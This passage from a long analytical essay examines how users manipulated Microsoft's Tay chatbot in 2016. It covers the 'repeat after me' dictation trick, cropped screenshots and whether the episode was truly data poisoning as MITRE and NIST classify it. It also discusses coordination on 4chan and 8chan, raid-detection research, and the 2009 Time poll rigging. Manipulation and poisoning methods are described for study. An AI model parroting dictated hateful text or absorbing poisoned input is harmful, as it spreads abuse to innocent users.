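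Quinn also called this "a quality issue", because Tay was doing something its makers had not intended. Quinn argued that companies had no excuse for being surprised, since users had recently tricked a soft drink company into tweeting *Mein Kampf*. In Quinn's view, designers who did not ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" had failed, and others were harmed as a result.

Sinders agreed and was fairly generous to the users, comparing them to video game players who walk into walls to see what breaks. She argued that people enjoy finding the limits of a machine, and that a company releasing a chatbot should expect it. If people could teach a bot to be racist, she considered that a design flaw and the responsibility of whoever built it. Business Insider instead blamed users who had exploited Tay's lack of understanding, writing that its racism was "not a product of Microsoft or of Tay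 itself."

In the apology, Peter Lee defended Microsoft by saying that nobody could foresee every misuse. That is true, but the defence is weak in Quinn's case. Gamergate had made Quinn a famous target more than a year before, and somebody at Microsoft wrote a reply condemning Gamergate, either before the launch or during the day. A rule for the word "Gamergate" would not have stopped a message that mentioned only Quinn's name. A broader rule against personal remarks about anyone outside the conversation would have covered Quinn and Jenner, and Microsoft could have written it without predicting who the attackers would be or what they would type. But that rule would also have stopped Tay from gossiping about celebrities, which a chatbot meant to entertain teenagers and young adults could hardly avoid.

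In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist who also performed improvised comedy, objected to fixing Tay with banned words or human moderators. He accepted that these could make it less offensive, but in his view the real problem was that it "had no idea what it was saying". He thought Tay needed just enough knowledge to notice when someone was playing with it. An improviser who hears an obscene suggestion from the audience can claim to have heard "mailbox" and carry on with the scene.

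Hammond's proposal would have helped with clumsy bait, but it seems less suited to "repeat after me", which a child might use for fun, or to a photograph sent without comment. An improviser understands what is wrong with the suggestion, and Tay would have needed much of that understanding to know when to pretend it had heard "mailbox". For these tactics, developers could more easily restrict what Tay could post than work out why someone had asked for it.

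### Private chats

Conversations with Tay on Kik, GroupMe and Twitter direct messages were not public. Neff and Nagy cite the technology writer Ethan Chiel, who reported that 4chan and 8chan users were sharing pictures of private conversations along with their method for making Tay repeat things.

In a private chat, a user could try twenty questions and show other people only the one that worked. On Twitter, the nineteen failures would also have been public, though few people would have looked for them. Private chats are also weaker evidence, because other people saw only the user's picture of a Kik chat and could not compare it with the original. A tweet had a public address and an ID, so until Microsoft deleted it, anyone could open it and see the conversation around it.

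According to Inverse's *5 Big Questions About Tay, Microsoft's Failed A.I. Twitter Chatbot* (2016), Tay's language began to match each user's as it built a profile of them. If that is right, someone who had spent an hour sending Tay racist jokes might have got replies that other users would not have got. A screenshot of only the last reply would make it look as though Tay talked to everyone that way.

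### What the screenshots left out

Twitter let readers check the context of public tweets. A screenshot of Tay's profile on Know Your Meme shows a "View conversation" link beneath its replies, which opened the messages they answered. A picture of a single reply did not include the working link. After Microsoft deleted the tweet, even people who still had its address could not use it to find the conversation.

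Users could mislead people this way without being dishonest. Someone might crop out the prompt because the reply was the funny part, or because the whole exchange did not fit on a phone screen. Without the "repeat after me" instruction, a tweet in which Tay had only copied a user's sentence appeared to show a chatbot that had become a Nazi.

Showing several tweets together strengthened the impression that Tay's personality had changed over the day. The Verge embedded a widely seen tweet that used screenshots to show Tay going from "humans are super cool" to "full nazi" in under 24 hours. But when The Verge looked through Tay's tweets, it found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had dictated. Tay could have produced those in its first minute if someone had known the command.

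News reports sometimes removed context in a similar way. The Washington Times printed the Holocaust question next to Tay's answer, but Ingram (2016), writing for Fortune, reported the answer simply as Tay saying that the Holocaust never happened. The Fortune article did mention that Tay's offensive posts had come in response to users' questions. Its summary of the answer was fair, but it made a four-word reply sound like a statement Tay had volunteered.

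Users posted screenshots on the imageboards to show off what they had got Tay to say and to prove that it had said it. The screenshots also introduced Tay to readers who had not heard of it and showed them that the chatbot would say things its makers plainly did not want. If a screenshot included the prompt, or the poster typed it underneath, readers could try it themselves. If the prompt was cropped out, they could still infer that some method existed and ask for it in the thread.

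People on /pol/ could therefore learn the trick from the same image that might convince people elsewhere that Tay had not been tricked. This didn't require planning, because users of the board wanted the prompt so they could try it, while people on Twitter were more likely to share the reply if it was shocking and unexplained.

Some of the missing context may still be recoverable. Know Your Meme cites a copy of the /pol/ post about Tay on 4plebs, which archives 4chan threads. The tweets are harder to recover. When Wikipedia editors looked for a full transcript two days after the launch, one replied that probably none existed, because Twitter let Microsoft delete tweets completely and nobody was known to be archiving everything users deleted.

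Hammond suggested that whenever Tay publicly tweeted something it had newly picked up from a user, it could name that user. He expected shame to stop even the nastiest attacks. This might have worked on people who used Twitter under their own names, but others were posting the tweets as trophies and might have been glad of the credit. Inverse reported that Microsoft had also begun to block abusive users, but a person with a spare account could get around a block. Even if naming users deterred no one, it would have made cropping much less effective, because everyone who saw the screenshot would have known that Tay had got the words from somebody else.

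## Whether the campaign changed Tay

Much of the press reported that trolls had taught Tay to be racist. A few people who read the conversations thought that users had only dictated the worst tweets and that Tay had learned nothing from them, which would mean the campaign barely changed it. If Tay did learn, what some users typed earlier could have led it to abuse people who had never heard of 4chan.

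### Taught or dictated

IEEE Spectrum published the fullest version of the first account in 2019. It acknowledged that trolls had used "repeat after me", but said Tay had also "internalized" some of their language and repeated it to other people unprompted. BuzzFeed News had also written in 2016 that users taught Tay hate speech, though in many of its examples users had dictated the words.

Much of the support for this account came from general beliefs about learning chatbots. Ingram, writing the day after the launch, called Tay an experiment in "real-time machine learning". The Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) said that Tay developed its conversation by incorporating the language of tweets people sent it. The Guardian granted that Tay was mostly repeating users, but added that "the nature of AI means that it learns from those interactions". These statements are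 weak evidence about Tay because Microsoft had never explained how, or how fast, the chatbot learned.

Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the security blog flyingpenguin, argued for the second account within days of the shutdown. He read the threads around Tay's tweets and reported that, among the tens of thousands of tweets he analysed, the cause of the objectionable ones was "almost always dictation". He compared the users to someone who records their own voice, plays it back and announces that the tape recorder is alive.

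Ottenheimer did not publish a count, and he described the examples he posted as a small, non-random sample. He also overstated his case in places, writing at one point that any objectionable statement started with "repeat after me". A high share of dictation shows where most of the abuse came from, but it does not show that Tay learned nothing. If users dictated 990 out of 1,000 abusive tweets, Tay could still have learned the other ten from them.

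He wrote that The Verge had reached the same conclusion, which isn't quite right. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that "many" of the nastiest were copies of what users had dictated, but its reporter also thought some of the bad things people were telling Tay seemed to be "sinking in". The Verge didn't publish a count either, so it's hard to tell how much "many" differs from "almost always". Both accounts support the claim that dictation produced a lot of the worst material.

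In a post on Exploring Possibility Space, Russell Thomas first argued that the command not only produced a tweet but also put the user's words into Tay's language system, where Tay could reuse and remix them in later conversations. On this view, the trolls taught Tay by dictating to it. At 5:25 p.m. the same day, he added that he now believed this argument was wrong. He had looked for dictated text that turned up again later and found none.

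Thomas looked for an unusual phrase that one user had dictated and Tay had later used with somebody who had never mentioned it. Learning would be the obvious explanation for such a case. He found none, but Microsoft had already deleted many of the tweets, so this is only modest evidence against learning. Ottenheimer nevertheless wrote that Thomas had "proved the analysis true", though Thomas himself called his claims extrapolations and hoped that someone would produce evidence against them.

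He had no doubt that trolls could poison a chatbot. He quoted a developer whose own bot had become "casually racist" a day or two after going live. The developer traced the change through the logs to one particularly vitriolic person. The bot improved over the following months as it talked to more people, though it still said something racist from time to time. This is an anecdote from an internet forum, but the developer had read the bot's logs, and nobody outside Microsoft had such records for Tay.

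An anonymous commenter on Thomas's post claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay, and said it was a search engine that had nothing to do with AI. The commenter compared its offensive replies to the results of a "Google bomb", in which many people link to a page using the same words so that Google shows it to anyone who searches for them. Nobody has verified the claim. Even if it is true, the comparison doesn't support the view that Tay learned nothing, because a Google bomb changes what other people see. One person's words could have reached another without any retraining if Tay added users' messages to the collection it searched, but not if it searched only material collected before the launch.

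### The order of the tweets

The screenshots that persuaded many people showed a friendly chatbot turning hateful in under a day. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations* (2025) prints four such tweets as examples of what Tay wrote "as it was learning from human interaction", and gives a date and time for each. It doesn't give the time zone, but we can work it out.

The earliest printed time is 8:32 p.m. on 23 March and the latest is 11:45 a.m. on 24 March. Tay's first tweet went out at 12:14 UTC on the 23rd and its last at 04:20 UTC on the 24th. Both printed times fall between those tweets only if the clock was between 7 hours 25 minutes and 8 hours 18 minutes ahead of UTC. The only time zone in that range is UTC+8, which covers Singapore and Perth.

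| Printed time | Pacific time, 23 March | Tweet |
|---|---|---|
| 8:32 p.m., 23 March | 5:32 a.m. | Says humans are "super cool" |
| 8:59 a.m., 24 March | 5:59 p.m. | Says it hates everybody |
| 11:41 a.m., 24 March | 8:41 p.m. | Wishes death on feminists |
| 11:45 a.m., 24 March | 8:45 p.m. | Praises Hitler and attacks Jews |

Tay posted the friendly tweet 18 minutes after launch. If Thomas's times are Pacific, it posted the other three after the "repeat after me" instructions appeared on /pol/ at 4:55 p.m. Tay could have produced tweets in this order by learning from trolls, or without learning anything if users found out in the afternoon how to dictate to it. The messages Tay was answering might help distinguish these explanations, but the paper's table omits them. Whoever chose the four tweets also had more than 90,000 to pick from.

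### Three replies that users did not dictate

Supporters of the "taught" account therefore need examples of tweets that users did not dictate. Three come up repeatedly, but the words in each could have come from the data Microsoft used to build Tay, from a template that the program filled in, or from people who talked to Tay that day. Tay would have learned the words from users only in the last case.

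In the first, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay's reply called Hitler "the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum gives this reply as its only example of Tay repeating what it had internalised, and The Washington Post used it to show that Tay's terrible tweets were not all repetition. Thomas, who recovered the exchange, agreed that it was not a case of "repeat after me".

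Tay may have given its answer about Gervais without trolls having taught it to. Thomas thought the program had joined related words together in a standard sentence. He suggested that if the user had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, Tay might have answered that he learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. The words in Tay's actual answer could easily have come from the launch data, since people had been arguing online about Hitler and atheism for years.

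The best argument that Tay learned its Gervais reply is that users sent it many messages about Hitler that day. If Tay was updating itself continually, those messages may have made his name more likely to come up. But the odd part of the reply is its link between Hitler and atheism, and nobody has produced a message from that day that connects the two. Smerity's point about the number of tweets applies here too. If only one in 10,000 of Tay's ordinary replies went wrong this badly, 95,000 tweets would contain nine or ten of them.

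The second example, Tay's answer that the Holocaust "was made up", is more likely to have been learned from users. Holocaust denial was the sort of thing /pol/ users would have sent to Tay, and the reply repeats a claim that deniers make. But the launch data could also have included Holocaust denial, or Tay could have used a stock answer to "did it happen?" questions.

New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) attributes the reply to an association that Tay drew from its training material and from what it had "subsequently" been exposed to, without choosing between the two. The essay also points out that Microsoft identified the training material only as "public data", so outsiders could not check whether the association was there from the start.

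The timing is only weak evidence of whether the campaign changed Tay's answer. If the viewer who took the surviving screenshot was in New York or London, Tay gave the answer at least four hours after the first /pol/ thread began. Trolls had time to influence it by then, but we don't know what Tay would have answered that morning.

In the third example, Tay gave two contradictory replies about Caitlyn Jenner. The hostile one complained that she had won "woman of the year". The Washington Post suggested that people's efforts to make Tay say certain things had confused it.

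The launch data explains this pair more simply. Glamour magazine had named Jenner one of its women of the year in autumn 2015, and people had argued about it online. The hostile and friendly replies read like tweets from opposite sides of that argument. A program that drew on public posts could return either one, depending on small differences in the question or on chance. The month-old tweet that Smerity found shows that Tay sometimes reused people's sentences.

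If trolls had changed how Tay replied about Jenner, we would expect friendly replies in the morning and hostile ones in the evening. Neither The Verge nor The Washington Post reported the order of the replies. The Verge also quoted contradictory tweets by Tay about feminism without reporting their order.

All three replies can be explained without that day's users. The Holocaust answer could still be learned output, and I would not rule that out for the Gervais reply, but the Jenner replies look more like old tweets.

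### Evidence that would settle the question

Logs of Tay's updates would be the most direct evidence, because they would show which messages Tay stored, when it began to use them and which earlier messages, if any, contributed to a particular reply. Microsoft could have used these logs to trace the Gervais or Holocaust answer to its source, much as the developer in Thomas's anecdote traced his bot's racism to one person.

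A before-and-after comparison could also work without any knowledge of Tay's design. Say 100 people ask Tay the same question in the morning, before the first /pol/ thread, and it gives two of them a hateful answer. That evening another 100 people ask, and 12 get one. Across both groups, 7 per cent of the answers are hateful. If nothing had changed, the typical chance difference between the groups would be:

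√(0.07 × 0.93 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points

The actual difference is 10 points, nearly three times as large, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The people asking would need to be new to Tay, because it might have adapted to people it had already talked to. They would also need to avoid topics that Microsoft had edited during the day.

Nobody ran this test, but someone with a complete set of Tay's tweets and the messages they answered could run a rough version. Users must have asked some questions many times, and the tweet IDs would show the order of the answers. The Verge and Ottenheimer both searched large numbers of tweets while they were still online, but neither reported such a comparison. Microsoft has not published its logs or any before-and-after results.

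### How Tay became a standard case of data poisoning

Security organisations have mostly treated the question as settled. In October 2020, Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) presented the matrix as a guide for security analysts, with contributions from 11 organisations. VentureBeat's *Microsoft and MITRE release framework to help fend off adversarial AI attacks* listed "the Microsoft Tay poisoning" among the well-known attacks that the matrix used as case studies.

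An early version of the case study survives as a copy on Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*. It blamed "average users of Twitter" for coordinating to exploit Tay's use of conversations as training data, and concluded that they had poisoned the data. It didn't mention "repeat after me". Its only sources were Microsoft's apology and the IEEE Spectrum article.

The catalogue later became MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), where Tay is case study AML.CS0009, "Tay Poisoning". The current entry names "4chan Users" as the attackers and Microsoft as the reporter, and breaks the attack into four steps:

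1. Users reached Tay through Twitter.
2. They took advantage of its use of conversations as training data.
3. They skewed that data with offensive messages, using "repeat after me".
4. Tay absorbed the language and repeated it, unprompted, to innocent users.

The third step in MITRE's entry is close to the claim that Thomas made and then withdrew. The fourth closely follows the IEEE Spectrum article, including its mention of an innocent user, and that article's only example was the Gervais reply. The entry now cites the article, the apology, and two public databases of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. One of them, the AI Incident Database, collects press reports about Tay, including one in which The Verge found that many of the nastiest tweets were copies. The entry doesn't include any logs or an example of a dictated phrase that Tay used again later.

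Microsoft's role makes the entry somewhat more credible, because the company had Tay's records and helped to publish the catalogue that called the incident poisoning. If its engineers knew that Tay had learned nothing, they had a chance to correct the entry. But the entry may have been written without checking the records, and the apology it cites contains only a general remark that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people".

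In its guide to attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls Tay the first example of a real-world poisoning attack. According to NIST, Tay "was updated in real-time based on user interactions", which makes it a warning about online learning. NIST cites only one source for the Tay attack, which it also cites for spammers' attempts to poison Gmail's filter. The guide doesn't describe any record of Tay's updates or any reply that changed.

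Other organisations also classify Tay as a case of data poisoning. *Subverting AI's Intellect*, published by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, gives it as a real-world example. INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, puts it first in a list of prominent cases. Repeating the classification strengthens it only if someone adds evidence about what happened inside Tay.

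The Tay entries do not describe enough to meet the definitions of data poisoning. Microsoft's security guidance defines it as "corrupting the training data", and MITRE's *Poison Training Data* describes attackers modifying the data, or its labels, to plant weaknesses in models trained on it. Making a chatbot repeat a sentence does neither if the chatbot does not retain the sentence.

The trolls may have put a great deal of abuse into a dataset that Microsoft meant to use later, without affecting anything Tay said that day. Microsoft's privacy terms let it keep anonymised conversations for up to a year, and the company had said that what Tay learned would inform future products. If this is what happened, the third step in MITRE's entry would be partly right and the fourth wrong. Microsoft could also have deleted the conversations before training anything on them.

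Later experiments have shown that people can poison chatbots through conversation, so the warning is sound whether or not it applies to Tay. But calling an attack poisoning affects which defence developers choose. Microsoft could have stopped people from using "repeat after me" by removing the command, but not by cleaning the training data. If Tay had also learned from its users, Microsoft would also have needed to remove what Tay had learned or restore the version launched that morning.

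## Who took part and how coordinated they were

Microsoft blamed Tay's tweets on "a coordinated attack by a subset of people", but it never said who those people were, how many took part or what made the attack coordinated. The company presumably had the records to answer all three questions, but everyone else has had to rely on forum threads, screenshots and press reports.

The participants seem to have included users of 4chan, users of 8chan, and people on Twitter who may have visited neither site. The groups overlap, because Tay was not on the imageboards. Someone who read about it on 4chan still had to talk to it through Twitter, Kik or GroupMe, and on Twitter they looked like any other user. We can hope to learn where people heard about Tay and where they learned to abuse it.

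### 4chan

The evidence is best for 4chan, because Russell Thomas read several /pol/ threads that week and Know Your Meme summarised the first one. The Washington Post was fairly cautious about the board's influence, writing that Tay had learned its behaviour "thanks in part" to trolls on /pol/.

At a rough guess, more than a hundred people posted in the first thread. Its 315 replies would have taken it past /pol/'s bump limit, and threads that passed the limit had a median of 134 posters in the sample that Hine and colleagues collected. This guess assumes that the Tay thread was typical. Others may have read it without posting, and Thomas also saw later threads.

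These posters were probably a small part of Tay's audience. If Thomas's times are Pacific, Tay kept tweeting for 10 hours 20 minutes after the thread began, and at its average rate it would have sent about 60,000 tweets in that time. If 134 people each got 50 replies, they would account for 6,700 of those tweets, or about 11 per cent.

Wikipedia editors disagreed about whether enough 4chan users took part to make a difference. In March 2017, one editor wrote on the article's discussion page that they had joined in from a Twitter account after hearing about Tay from a growing number of 4chan users who had a "consensus" to wreck it. Nobody has verified this claim. Another editor, who had removed an unsourced mention of 4chan from the article, thought quite a lot of 4chan users had probably joined in, but that breaking the bot would have taken many more.

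The second editor's argument depends on how people attacked Tay. If Tay learned the phrases it received most often, a group sending a tenth of the messages might have had little effect on its tweets. But "repeat after me" let one person produce as many hateful tweets as they had time to dictate, so a hundred people could easily produce enough for a news report.

### 8chan

There is much less evidence about 8chan's role than about 4chan's. BuzzFeed News mentioned 8chan in only part of one sentence, reporting that word had spread on both sites and that "factions of both communities" were tricking Tay. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, wrote that many of the pranksters came from 4chan and 8chan, but did not say how he knew.

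Ethan Chiel wrote the most specific report, about users sharing the repeat trick and their private chats with Tay. The news site Fusion published it on 24 March 2016 and blamed both 4chan and 8chan in the headline.

Chiel's article is now hard to find. New America attributes it to Splinter, a later name for Fusion's website. Corbin Davenport lists an archived copy among the sources for an episode about Tay on his technology history podcast. Neff and Nagy's summary is easier to consult, but it does not distinguish between what happened on 8chan and on 4chan.

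No readable copy of an 8chan thread about Tay has turned up. The press reports don't give a thread's title, time or number of replies, or establish which board it was on, and any user could create a board on 8chan. Know Your Meme cites an archived 4chan post, but in practice people have to rely on the site's own summary and Thomas's notes.

Some 8chan users very likely took part, since Chiel and BuzzFeed News both reported it within a day of the shutdown. Their number is unknown. The Washington Post and IEEE Spectrum mention only 4chan.

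### Twitter users outside the boards

Some people joined in because of what they saw on Twitter. BuzzFeed News described one such user, who had noticed what others were getting away with. Anyone could click from Tay's replies to the messages that had prompted them and learn the "repeat after me" trick without visiting an imageboard or talking to anyone who had.

If Thomas was right that a Twitter user discovered the trick, the board's users spread the campaign's most effective tactic but did not invent it, although the discoverer could also have been a /pol/ reader. Thomas identifies the person who posted the instructions by what looks like a Twitter handle, so at least one important participant probably used both sites.

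### The dispute over coordination

The day before it apologised, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users" in a statement that DW's *A racist machine* quoted. IFLScience similarly wrote that some of the people who interacted with Tay had organised a systematic campaign. IEEE Spectrum also called the episode a coordinated effort, and said a 4chan post had urged users to flood Tay with abuse.

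Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, didn't believe the campaign was coordinated. He allowed that some of the trolls might have been working together, but agreed with a Twitter user that it "doesn't take coordination" for people to send a chatbot things they find funny. In his view, outsiders constantly mistake the spontaneous behaviour of a subculture for an organised conspiracy. He found it odd that AI developers, whose work depended on undirected, emergent behaviour, had been so quick to see "a centralized plot".

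Microsoft had not explicitly alleged a centralised plot. Walker also accepted that once people had worked out the "repeat after me" trick, "channer types" were soon using it to make Tay tweet the most offensive things they could think of. If they learned the trick from each other, they coordinated in a weak sense, even if nobody was in charge.

The /pol/ users whom Thomas described as trolling Tay "essentially at random" had all chosen the same target, in threads about that chatbot. His description applies mainly to the hours before the instructions appeared. After that, anyone reading the thread had a method that worked.

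### Four levels of coordination

Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate four things that people might mean by "coordinated":

- **Shared target:** people go after the same thing because someone has told them about it.
- **Shared method:** people pass on a technique, and others use it.
- **Division of labour:** people take on different jobs towards the same end, such as finding tricks, setting up accounts and sending messages.
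- **Central plan:** a person or small group decides what should happen, and others carry it out.

| Level | 4chan | 8chan | Other Twitter users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared target | Strong evidence | Moderate | Moderate |
| Shared method | Strong, after the instructions appeared | Moderate | Moderate |
| Division of labour | Very weak | None | None |
| Central plan | Weak | None | None |

The long /pol/ thread is good evidence of a shared target, and the posted instructions are good evidence of a shared method. Both 8chan ratings rest mostly on Chiel's report. The Twitter ratings rest on BuzzFeed News' description of people copying each other, which included one clear example.

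The Washington Post described "a sustained effort by some" to teach Tay to support Gamergate, but this effort need not have been organised. Gamergate had many supporters on Twitter who already liked to argue about it, and dozens of them could have asked Tay for its opinion without knowing about each other.

One person found the trick, another posted it, others tried it out, and a few drew pictures of Tay, but they could have done these things without anyone assigning them. Clearer evidence of an organised division of labour would be someone setting up Twitter accounts for others to use. Hine and colleagues saw this in threads about other raids, but nobody has reported it in Tay's case.

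The evidence for a central plan is the post that IEEE Spectrum described and the Wikipedia editor's claim of a consensus. IEEE Spectrum did not quote the post, and Know Your Meme's account is milder. Even if a post did urge users to flood Tay with abuse, readers could have ignored it, and users could agree that the bot would be fun to wreck without having a plan for doing it. A list of messages to send or a time to start would be more convincing, but neither has surfaced.

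Microsoft was right that the attack was coordinated if the company meant that people shared a target and a method, but Walker was probably right that there was no central plot. The evidence supports these conclusions, but it doesn't show how much of the abuse came from the boards or how much would have happened without them.

### How researchers measured raids on YouTube

Later in 2016, Hine and colleagues found a way to look for raids in data rather than in people's accounts of them. They describe raids as "semi-organized". Typically someone posted a link to a video or a hashtag with the words "you know what to do", and others used the thread to share screenshots of the target's reaction. The researchers looked at timing rather than searching for explicit calls for raids, because such calls broke 4chan's rules and could get a user banned, so a search for them would miss many raids.

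They took 10,809 /pol/ threads that linked to YouTube, and the comments on the 19,568 videos in those links. Since some threads lasted much longer than others, they put all of them on one scale:

scaled time = (time − time of link) / (time of last post − time of link)

Scaled time is 0 when the link is posted and 1 when the thread's last post appears. If someone posts a link at noon and the thread ends at 2 p.m., a YouTube comment at 1 p.m. has a scaled time of 0.5 and one at 11 a.m. has a scaled time of −0.5. The researchers kept the 35 per cent of their comments that fell between −10 and +10.

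For 14 per cent of the videos, commenting peaked while the thread was live. The thread's lifetime takes up one twentieth of the scale, so we would expect 5 per cent if peaks were spread evenly. This comparison is a bit unfair, because people often link to new videos, which attract comments anyway. Hine and colleagues acknowledged that a peak alone did not show that a raid had taken place.

Their second measure asked how closely the posts and comments moved together. Suppose people post in a thread at 0, 10 and 30 minutes, and comments appear on the video at 2, 12 and 32 minutes. Subtract every post time from every comment time:

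| | Post at 0 | Post at 10 | Post at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment at 2 | 2 | −8 | −28 |
| Comment at 12 | 12 | 2 | −18 |
| Comment at 32 | 32 | 22 | 2 |

The difference of 2 minutes appears three times and every other difference only once, so the best estimate is that the comments lag the posts by 2 minutes. Real differences rarely match exactly, so the researchers smoothed them into a curve and took its highest point. They expected a lag close to zero in a raid, because people would post in the thread and comment on the video at about the same time.

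They then counted comments that contained a word from Hatebase, a public list of hate speech terms. The more such comments a video received per second while the thread was live, the closer the lag was to zero. Videos where the share of hateful comments rose after the link appeared were also more closely synchronised with their threads than videos where it did not. A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in 100.

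Finally, they checked whether the same accounts commented on several videos. For each pair of videos, they divided the number of accounts that commented on both by the number that commented on either. If 40 accounts comment on one video, 30 on another and 10 on both, the overlap is 10/60, or about 0.17. Videos that shared many commenters with at least one other video also tended to be synchronized with their /pol/ threads, as we would expect if the same people were raiding repeatedly.

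These results make it hard to believe that /pol/ had no effect on the comments, but they are less conclusive about any particular video. A clip of a terrorist attack could set off angry posts on /pol/ and hateful comments on YouTube in the same hour, even if nobody went from one site to the other, and people who follow political videos often comment on several. Hine and colleagues said that they could not classify individual raids and that their word list could not detect sarcasm or other context.

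The method also can't show whether people agreed to do anything. A hundred people who each click a link and leave a nasty comment would produce much the same timing as a hundred people following orders. So it can help detect a shared target, but it can't distinguish Walker's spontaneous subculture from a central plan.

### What the same test on Tay would need

Hine and colleagues began collecting threads three months after Tay's launch, so their data can't settle the question. To run their test on Tay, someone would need:

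- every post about Tay on 4chan and 8chan, with its time
- every message that people sent to Tay on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe, with its time and a code for each account
- Tay's replies, including the tweets that Microsoft deleted

Archives may hold enough of the 4chan posts, but Microsoft is the only likely source for the private messages. As early as the evening of 24 March, Durusau (2016) asked in *AI Masters Go, Twitter, Not So Much (Log from @TayandYou?)* whether anyone had a complete log of Tay's tweets. He said he preferred history "where data doesn't disappear", but nobody replied on his blog.

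The test would also need changes. Hine and colleagues could compare thousands of videos, but there was only one Tay. Its traffic probably rose in the American evening regardless of what happened on /pol/, where activity may have risen too. The two could therefore look synchronised just because people had finished work.

A better approach would be to track individual phrases. If people sent Tay "repeat after me" twice a minute in the half hour before the instructions appeared on /pol/ and 20 times a minute in the half hour after, while other messages to Tay stayed level, an ordinary evening rise would not explain the increase. If the phrase had already reached 20 a minute before the /pol/ post, the trick was already spreading on Twitter when the board picked it up. Researchers could do the same with every phrase that users shared, and check that no popular tweet had publicised it at the same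 time.

Nobody outside Microsoft knows how concentrated the abuse was, though the account codes would show it. "A subset of people" would be a fair description if 30 accounts had sent most of the dictated messages, but Walker's picture of a crowd having fun would be more plausible if 5,000 accounts had sent one or two each.

### Whether organised abuse excuses the design

In Microsoft's apology, Peter Lee took "full responsibility" only for failing to foresee what happened. He did not say that Microsoft should have built Tay differently regardless of who talked to it.

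Many people on Twitter were less critical of Microsoft. Neff and Nagy read 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, and found two broad reactions. Some people treated Tay as a victim, an innocent program that Twitter, millennials or humanity had corrupted. One asked why Microsoft should apologise for holding up a mirror. Others treated Tay as a threat and compared it to the killer machines in the Terminator films. Neff and Nagy found neither view satisfying, because one attributes everything to bad people and the other to runaway technology. Both views also make it easy to forget that someone had decided what Tay could do and where to release it.

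Matt Scherer, writing for the Future of Life Institute, also thought the press had concentrated on the trolls rather than the designers. He had some sympathy for the designers. He reasoned that rules of politeness vary between cultures and situations, so nobody could program all of them in advance, and that a system that can't learn bad things may also fail to learn good ones.

But he also saw problems with blaming the people a system learns from. It may be impossible to trace where the system learned a behaviour. If it learned the behaviour from thousands of small contributions, holding any one contributor responsible seems unfair. People can also teach a system something bad without meaning to. For these reasons, he expected the law to give developers some duty to guard their systems against corruption, though he thought courts would struggle to enforce it when a system's workings were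 secret.

Scherer assumed that Tay had learned from its users, and his arguments apply less well to cases where users told it exactly what to say. If someone told Tay to repeat a slur, any surviving message shows who chose the words, which makes that user easier to blame. The designers also lose their best excuse, because Microsoft could have removed the repeat command without limiting what Tay could learn.

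What happened to Tay was also probably foreseeable. NDTV described a 2014 game called *Bot or Not?*, in which players guessed whether they were talking to a person or a program. The program learned from previous conversations, and the game's maker, Anthony Garvan, said that things began to go wrong after it became popular on Reddit. Lee wrote that Microsoft had stress-tested Tay "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". That aim is sensible if the testers are standing in for ordinary users, but somebody also needed to try to make Tay say something terrible.

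Microsoft's experience in Asia may have made this seem less urgent. BuzzFeed News noted that the company's bots in China and Japan had never caused anything similar. Vanian thought the Chinese bot, XiaoIce, behaved well partly because of censorship, since the authorities would probably have shut down anyone who trolled it. If he was right, Microsoft could not reproduce that protection on Twitter.

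Coordination is a weak excuse for Microsoft because the attack did not depend on it. A company might reasonably fail to plan for 10,000 people acting together to overwhelm a system that could withstand any one of them, but one person could have found Tay's repeat command and dictated a call for genocide. Microsoft would then have had the same flaw to fix, though perhaps far fewer tweets to delete. The boards helped the trick spread quickly, and the people who spread it can be blamed for that, but Microsoft was still responsible for the flaw.

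The users share the blame with Microsoft, as Chiel implied by writing that the episode was "on Microsoft too". Microsoft could have made the abuse harder, but it didn't make anyone want to do it. People who dictated slurs to Tay knew what they were writing, and somebody chose Zoe Quinn as a target.

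## An earlier campaign: the 2009 Time poll and reCAPTCHA

In April 2009, 4chan users were rigging an online poll run by Time magazine. When Time added a test called reCAPTCHA to keep out their voting programs, they tried to corrupt the test by giving it the same wrong answer thousands of times. reCAPTCHA did learn from what the public typed, but it didn't adopt the wrong answer, and the users ended up voting by hand. Corrupting reCAPTCHA required coordination, which was useful against Tay but not necessary, because one person could make the chatbot repeat a slur.

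/pol/ did not exist yet, and the campaign began on /b/, 4chan's busiest board. The fullest account comes from Paul Lamere, who wrote the blog Music Machinery and interviewed a leading participant, who called himself Zombocom, in the group's chatroom. Zombocom was describing his own success, so the details of who did what depend a good deal on his word, though anyone could check the result.

### Rigging the poll

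Time asked the public to rate candidates for World's Most Influential Person from 1 to 100. One candidate was Christopher Poole, the founder of 4chan, under his online name "moot". Each vote was a request to a web address that contained the candidate's number and a rating. Music Machinery's *Inside the precision hack* (2009) describes how people soon wrote "autovoters", programs that sent these requests repeatedly. They also planted links that voted for Poole when someone opened a page, so fans of the Korean singer Rain, a rival candidate, could vote for Poole just by visiting a Rain forum.

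At first Time did not check that ratings fell between 1 and 100, and Poole's average reached 300 per cent while everyone else's fell far below zero. Time threw out millions of votes and began to require a code with each vote, calculated from a secret word. But it had left the secret word inside the voting program that visitors downloaded, and one of the group found it. Time also blocked any computer that voted for the same candidate twice within 13 seconds, so the autovoters used the wait between votes for Poole to vote down his rivals.

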